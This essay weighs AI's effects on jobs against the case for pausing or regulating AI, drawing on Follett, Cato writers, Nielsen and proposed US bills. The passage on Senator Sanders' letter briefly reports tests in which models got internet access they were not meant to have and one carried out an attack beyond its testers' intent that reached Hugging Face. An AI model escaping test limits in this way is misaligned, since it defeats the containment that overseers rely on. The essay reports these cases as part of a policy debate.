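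Optimists may point out that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task for which they give up less other work than a machine would, but this doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 10 reports or handle 4 phone calls, and a person can write 1 report or handle 2 calls. The machine gives up 2.5 reports for every call and the person gives up half a report, so the person has the comparative advantage in calls. If machines are scarce, companies will keep them on reports and hire people for the phones. But if anyone can rent as many machines as they like for $2 an hour, a call handled by machine costs 50 cents, so a person who handles two calls an hour can earn at most $1 an hour.

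Computing power is expensive and scarce for now, which protects people's wages. People may also prefer a human nurse or teacher even when a machine is cheaper. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expects such roles to last longest. He told Knowable Magazine that artificial general intelligence, which could do any cognitive task, might otherwise leave "few unique economic roles for human workers".

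When cars replaced horses, the owner of a livery stable could sell it and open a garage, but there was no new work for most of the horses, because engines did nearly everything that people had used horses for. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that machines would replace human workers in the same way. So far he has been wrong, because people can learn new tasks much more readily than horses can. His prediction would become more plausible if machines learned the new tasks faster than people did.

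### How quickly machines spread

A machine that can do a job may still take decades to come into wide use. In a February 2024 essay for Human Progress, Joakim Book compared AI with tractors. In the 1930s, two or three decades after the first tractors, American farms still had more horsepower from horses than from engines, and tractors overtook horses only after the Second World War. Early tractors were weak, and farmers had to buy petrol for them, while horses ate grass. Labour was also cheap during the Depression. Farmers switched when tractors improved and factory wages drew workers away. Book expected AI to spread just as gradually, with people and machines working side by side.

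Tractors also had to become more versatile, because the first models did only a few jobs well. They spread through the Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took another two decades to reach the Corn Belt, according to the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (2026), which reports research by Daniel Gross of Harvard Business School. Language models were general from the start, and a company can begin using one without buying new machinery, so the tractor may be a poor guide to how quickly they will spread. Book noticed that AI competes with highly paid workers and costs little to run, which by his own reasoning should speed up adoption.

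Book also pointed to the small size of the American AI market. It was worth about $100 billion, a fraction of a per cent of the economy, and he thought even a sevenfold rise within the decade would fall short of a revolution. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that companies' AI-related investment has passed $1 trillion worldwide this year. Investment and market size are different measures, but AI has become a large part of the economy sooner than Book expected. The use of AI fits his essay better, since a quarter of US workplaces use it four years after ChatGPT's release, though this is more than businesses predicted six months ago.

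### The labour market in late 2026

US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026. Such a low rate would be unlikely if machines had already put masses of people out of work, so on this point the evidence still supports Follett. But Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce that month. People without a job who aren't looking for one don't count as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, and over the year hourly pay rose by 3 per cent while prices rose by 3.7 per cent. Ageing and lower immigration can also shrink a workforce, so none of this is clear evidence about AI.

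Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022.

The layoff count and the construction figure measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show a net gain. The layoff count leaves out jobs that companies never filled and includes any cuts they blamed on AI for appearances. The construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. In June Goldman itself used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in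 May but only 1,265 in October, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no such gap. Companies were mostly hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing people, and the declines were concentrated in work where AI does the task itself instead of helping someone do it. The paper calls its findings descriptive, not proof that AI caused the gap. The gap narrows after controlling for education, and part of it opened before generative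 AI.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when it counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the first study's result, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from that study's exposed occupations but does not count as unemployed in the second. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), suggests that something like this is happening. New graduates from the most exposed subjects had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

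Pay may therefore be a better measure of harm than unemployment. Vardi noted in 2016 that American wages had been falling relative to GDP since 1970. AI did not start that decline, which began long before ChatGPT, but the decline shows that workers' share of income can shrink for decades while most of them have jobs, as it did in Britain during Engels' pause.

*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that displaced workers aged 35 and over are suffering most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Goldman expects worse to come. It thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have usually held off on automation layoffs until recessions. If they do so again, most of the effect on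 jobs will stay hidden until the next downturn.

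## The case for optimism and against restricting AI

Follett's optimism about technology comes mostly from her historical work. *Centers of Progress* is about places where people made great advances, and *The Grim Old Days* is about how badly most people lived before the Industrial Revolution. Neither book is about AI, so readers have to judge how far the lessons apply to it.

### Forty inventive cities

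According to the Cato Institute summary of *Centers of Progress*, most of the book's forty cities reached their creative peak in peacetime. Most were also socially, intellectually and economically free, open to trade and other cultures, and populous.

Hangzhou under China's Song dynasty is one of Follett's examples. The Song court settled there after northern invaders captured its old capital in 1127. A treaty in 1141 brought a long peace, for which the Song paid yearly in silver and silk. The city grew to perhaps a million people and traded by canal and sea. Strings of coins were awkward for large payments, so its merchants issued paper notes instead, as merchants in Sichuan had done around 1000. This fits Follett's pattern well, since the invention came from traders who lived close together and were free to experiment.

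The government took over the Hangzhou notes in 1160, and in the next century officials paid for war by printing far too many. A libertarian could reasonably treat that as a warning about governments. But in Sichuan the state had stepped in because some merchants failed to honour their notes, so the history of paper money is also an argument for rules.

Follett chose her forty cities because they changed the world, so they can't show that freedom causes progress. She would need to compare them with other cities, including free and crowded ones that invented little. Invention may also cause crowding, because inventive cities get rich and wealth attracts people. Nor does progress always require peace. American companies learned to mass-produce penicillin during the Second World War, largely because the army needed it.

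The divisions of Germany and Korea are better evidence for the optimists than a list of cities. Each country split into two states whose people had shared a language and a history, and the freer state became much richer. The economist Carl Frey, in Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, argues that progress can reverse when entrenched institutions block new ideas, though he does not think that "every technology out there is good". This is a strong case for letting newcomers compete, but it has little bearing on whether a government should test an AI model before release, since West Germany grew rich with plenty of safety rules.

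### Life before industry

According to its publisher, Follett's *The Grim Old Days* is a 576-page book whose topics include deadly dentistry, streets that served as open sewers, and famines that drove people to cannibalism. It seems to have had no substantial reviews yet. Follett published 21 essays in the series that preceded the book, from March 2023 to August 2025. They cover subjects such as drinking water, old age and artificial light, but none is about AI.

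This history supports optimism by showing how much people gained from technology. Follett is right to correct the belief that peasants led healthy, leisurely lives, because anyone who holds it will think industry made people worse off. The history also makes the harm of stopping invention easier to see, because if a ruler had frozen technology in 1700, later generations would have had to rely on the dentistry of that time.

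The preindustrial past is the wrong baseline for judging a pause in AI development, because a pause would leave people with the medicine of 2026. An optimist could reply that people in 2226 may find today's cancer wards as grim as Follett finds early dentistry. That is a good reply if AI will bring the improvement, but only evidence about AI can show that it will. According to the notes to her interview on Infinite Loops, "progress should never be taken for granted". A cautious person could agree, because if progress is fragile, people have a reason to protect it from a disastrous invention as well as from bad regulation.

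### What her guests hoped for and feared

Follett's guests supplied most of the detail about AI's benefits. In the Human Progress transcript of his interview, Duffield described a young man with a cognitive difficulty who ran a lawn-mowing business. Answering emails could take him longer than mowing the lawns, until he used ChatGPT to turn his rough notes into business English. Duffield was most excited that AI could deal with badly designed systems, such as county websites and payroll software, on people's behalf. He also hoped that chemists could use AI to predict how molecules would behave before making them.

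His hope for drug discovery has held up fairly well. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026) reports the start of a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, of rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs that Insilico found with AI. In an earlier trial of only 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity in twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. AI has sped up the early work that Duffield described, but drugs still have to be tested in people, and most that enter human trials fail.

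Duffield was less worried about fake videos than many people were. In 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Few believed it, because days earlier the real Zelensky had appeared on the streets of Kyiv urging them to fight. Duffield worried more that AI could give competent help to terrorists, most of whom, he said, "just aren't very bright". Yet he thought many kinds of misuse would be worse if only some people had AI, and in the version that Human Progress emailed to readers, he warns against trying to "gate it away from the everyman".

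Pethokoukis has larger hopes, mostly for technology in general. In the Human Progress transcript, he talks about abundant clean energy, a single vaccine against every virus, and defences against asteroids. He calls people who believe they can build a better future "up-wing" and their opponents "down-wing". When Follett asks him "who exactly are today's enemies of progress", he answers that you can recognise them by their first reaction to AI, that it will kill us or take all our jobs.

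That test identifies frightened people but doesn't show whether they have a good reason to be frightened. "It's easy to say people should be more open to change," Follett said, and her best question was what Pethokoukis would tell someone whose career or home town might suffer. He conceded that some people's lives may get worse, and said that people need to believe there will be programmes to retrain them.

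### The cost of bans and delay

In her 2016 Human Progress post, Follett wrote that banning mechanised looms "would have prevented everyone from enjoying cheaper clothing", and that a ban on cars would have deprived everyone of modern transport. The argument is stronger than it may look because the losses from a ban are hard to see. Newspapers can name a person injured by a machine, but nobody can name the people a banned machine would have helped, and politicians have little reason to count them.

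Nuclear power is a good example, and one of Pethokoukis's favourites. He complains that countries shut down reactors and then had to go back to coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that Germany's decision to close its reactors caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution. Radiation was a serious concern, but the people who feared it gave too little weight to the harm from coal smoke.

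Some rough numbers show how much the cost of delay can prove about AI. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, which is more than any of Follett's guests promised, and that a pause would postpone this by a year. The pause would cost about 60 million lives, while extinction would cost more than 8 billion. The pause would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

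60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points.

If AI would save one million lives a year, which is still an enormous benefit, the threshold falls to about one chance in 8,000.

The harm done by delaying AI is a powerful argument against people who fear only disruption. It is much weaker against those who think AI could kill everyone, unless the chance of that is tiny or a pause would not reduce it. Optimists can reasonably argue that both are true. A pause that bound only the most careful companies might even increase the danger by letting careless ones take the lead.

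Follett doesn't appear to have commented on the best-known call for a pause, an open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Her fullest remarks on regulating AI come from her interview with Jennifer Huddleston, probably recorded late that year. In the Human Progress transcript, Follett refers to "bad proposals" and "troubling approaches to regulating AI technology", but describes herself as "someone who doesn't specialize in this". She says that the potential benefits of new technologies, including AI and social media, are "very much under discussed". She mentions people's fear that AI will "go rogue and actually destroy the world", but never asks Huddleston whether it is justified. The unsigned introduction to the Human Progress email about the interview includes the complaint that people rarely discuss "the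 potential costs of stifling digital innovation".

### Cato's reply to Senator Sanders

Follett's colleagues have made more specific arguments. In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause. He cited tests in which AI models had got out of control, and new viruses that Stanford researchers had created with AI's help. Follett's colleague Juan Londoño (2026) replied in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that these events were poor reasons to stop and in some cases reasons to go faster.

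Londoño wrote that Anthropic and Meta had accidentally given their models internet access during tests designed to run without it, so the fault was human. He conceded that the OpenAI case was stronger, because the model carried out a more complex attack than its testers intended and the attack reached Hugging Face, another AI company. He agreed that people should take the risk of losing control seriously, but thought the right response was to build better test environments. He also argued that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead.

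Human error is not a very comforting explanation, because people who run powerful models will keep making mistakes, and a model that is safe only when its testers set everything up correctly isn't very safe. The argument about defenders is better, at least against a pause in one country, because foreign developers could catch up. It is weaker against a pause that everyone observed, since attackers wouldn't get better models either.

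Londoño's strongest example was the viruses. They infect bacteria, and in the laboratory they quickly overcame *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But he overstated his case when he wrote that a pause "will stop these sorts of breakthroughs from happening". University researchers made the viruses with a specialised biology model, and a pause at three companies would not have prevented that. Farmers and doctors could also keep using existing AI during a pause. A pause would delay only the advances that require a more capable model, and nobody knows how many those are.

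### What Congress is considering

The main proposals in Congress are less drastic than the word "ban" suggests. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
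- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Follett's example of the looms applies most directly to a law that permanently bans a technology. Testing before release delays a technology for as long as the test takes, and a temporary pause makes people go without its benefits for longer. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful and may not delay anything. Any of these policies could still be a bad idea, but an opponent would have to show that its own harms outweigh its benefits.

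The optimists' best reply is that a rule can have the same effect as a ban. In 1865 Parliament limited self-propelled vehicles on British roads to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required somebody to walk ahead with a red flag. It didn't lift the main restrictions until 1896. The United States never banned nuclear power, but companies began building very few reactors there after the 1970s, partly because of regulation and partly because of high costs and weak demand for electricity.

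Cars also show what better rules can do. In 1921 about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. The rate had fallen to 5.5 by 1966, when Congress passed the first national vehicle safety law, and to about 1.2 by 2024. An optimist could point out that much of the improvement came before that law, though by then states already had driving licences and traffic lights. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drive more recklessly, which cancels out the benefit. Most later studies have found a smaller effect. Regulation seems to have been one of several causes of the improvement, and it didn't require Americans to give up their cars.

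Pethokoukis accepts some restrictions. He told Follett that there is a good kind of environmentalism, which means wanting clean air and no "lead in our gasoline" because people will be healthier. The United States got rid of leaded gasoline through regulation and eventually a ban. So he objects to rules that do more harm than good, which is hard to disagree with but leaves open which AI rules those are.

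Cato Institute writers usually start from the success of the internet. Cato's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill the World’s Next Tech Revolution* notes that seven of the world's ten most valuable companies are American technology giants, and partly credits light regulation. That may well be right, although America also had a huge home market and plentiful venture capital. The value of those companies also doesn't measure how dangerous their next product will be.

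Duffield's more developed alternative is to hold users responsible for misuse, just as the law lets people sell printers that can copy government secrets. In December 2022 he thought it was too early for much regulation, because nobody yet knew how people would use or misuse the new tools. He also argued that programs that produce text and pictures deserve the same constitutional protection as the printing press. His rule works well when a user chooses to do harm, but badly when an AI agent does something its user never asked for, which a printer cannot do. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule is aimed at that case.

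### Knowledge and the power to destroy

Michael Nielsen (2024), a scientist who worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, raises a deeper problem in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*. He agrees with the optimists that science has brought mostly wonderful things. But as people understand the world better, they can build more powerful tools, which increase the good and the harm that an individual or a small group can do. Nielsen worries that somebody will eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple instructions that a few people with ordinary education and resources could follow cheaply to cause a catastrophe. AI might make this happen sooner by speeding up science. He concludes that people have to supply safety along with progress.

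Nobody knows of such a recipe today, and Nielsen admits that his belief that one exists rests partly on intuition. He does have suggestive examples, including researchers who accidentally made mousepox far deadlier. He also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that nobody can separate them. For example, the method used to design the bacteria-killing viruses that Londoño praised might also help somebody design dangerous ones. The developers of the model used in that work seem to have recognized this risk, because they left viruses that infect people out of its training data. The researchers still got their result with that restriction in place.

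Duffield and Nielsen disagree most clearly about access to powerful AI. Duffield wants ordinary people to have it because he fears what governments and armies would do if only they had it. Nielsen fears what a doomsday cult would do with it, and he points out that a perfectly obedient AI would make this worse. Both dangers are real. Wide access is safer as long as defenders can keep up with attackers, but if a recipe for ruin turns out to be easy to find and hard to defend against, one malicious user would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

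The optimists' main reply, which comes from Zimet, is that knowledge also protects people. Nielsen accepts that it can, but an effective missile shield, for example, is worth much more if engineers finish it before many countries have missiles. Optimists can also object that the officials who decide which research to hold back might abuse that power or choose badly. Nielsen has no easy answer to this. Von Neumann didn't expect one, and thought the only safeguard was a long series of small, correct decisions.

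Follett told Huddleston that she wanted to "contend with all of these challenges" while keeping policy open enough for people to enjoy the benefits. Nielsen could agree, but he would ask who will address the challenges and whether they will do it in time.
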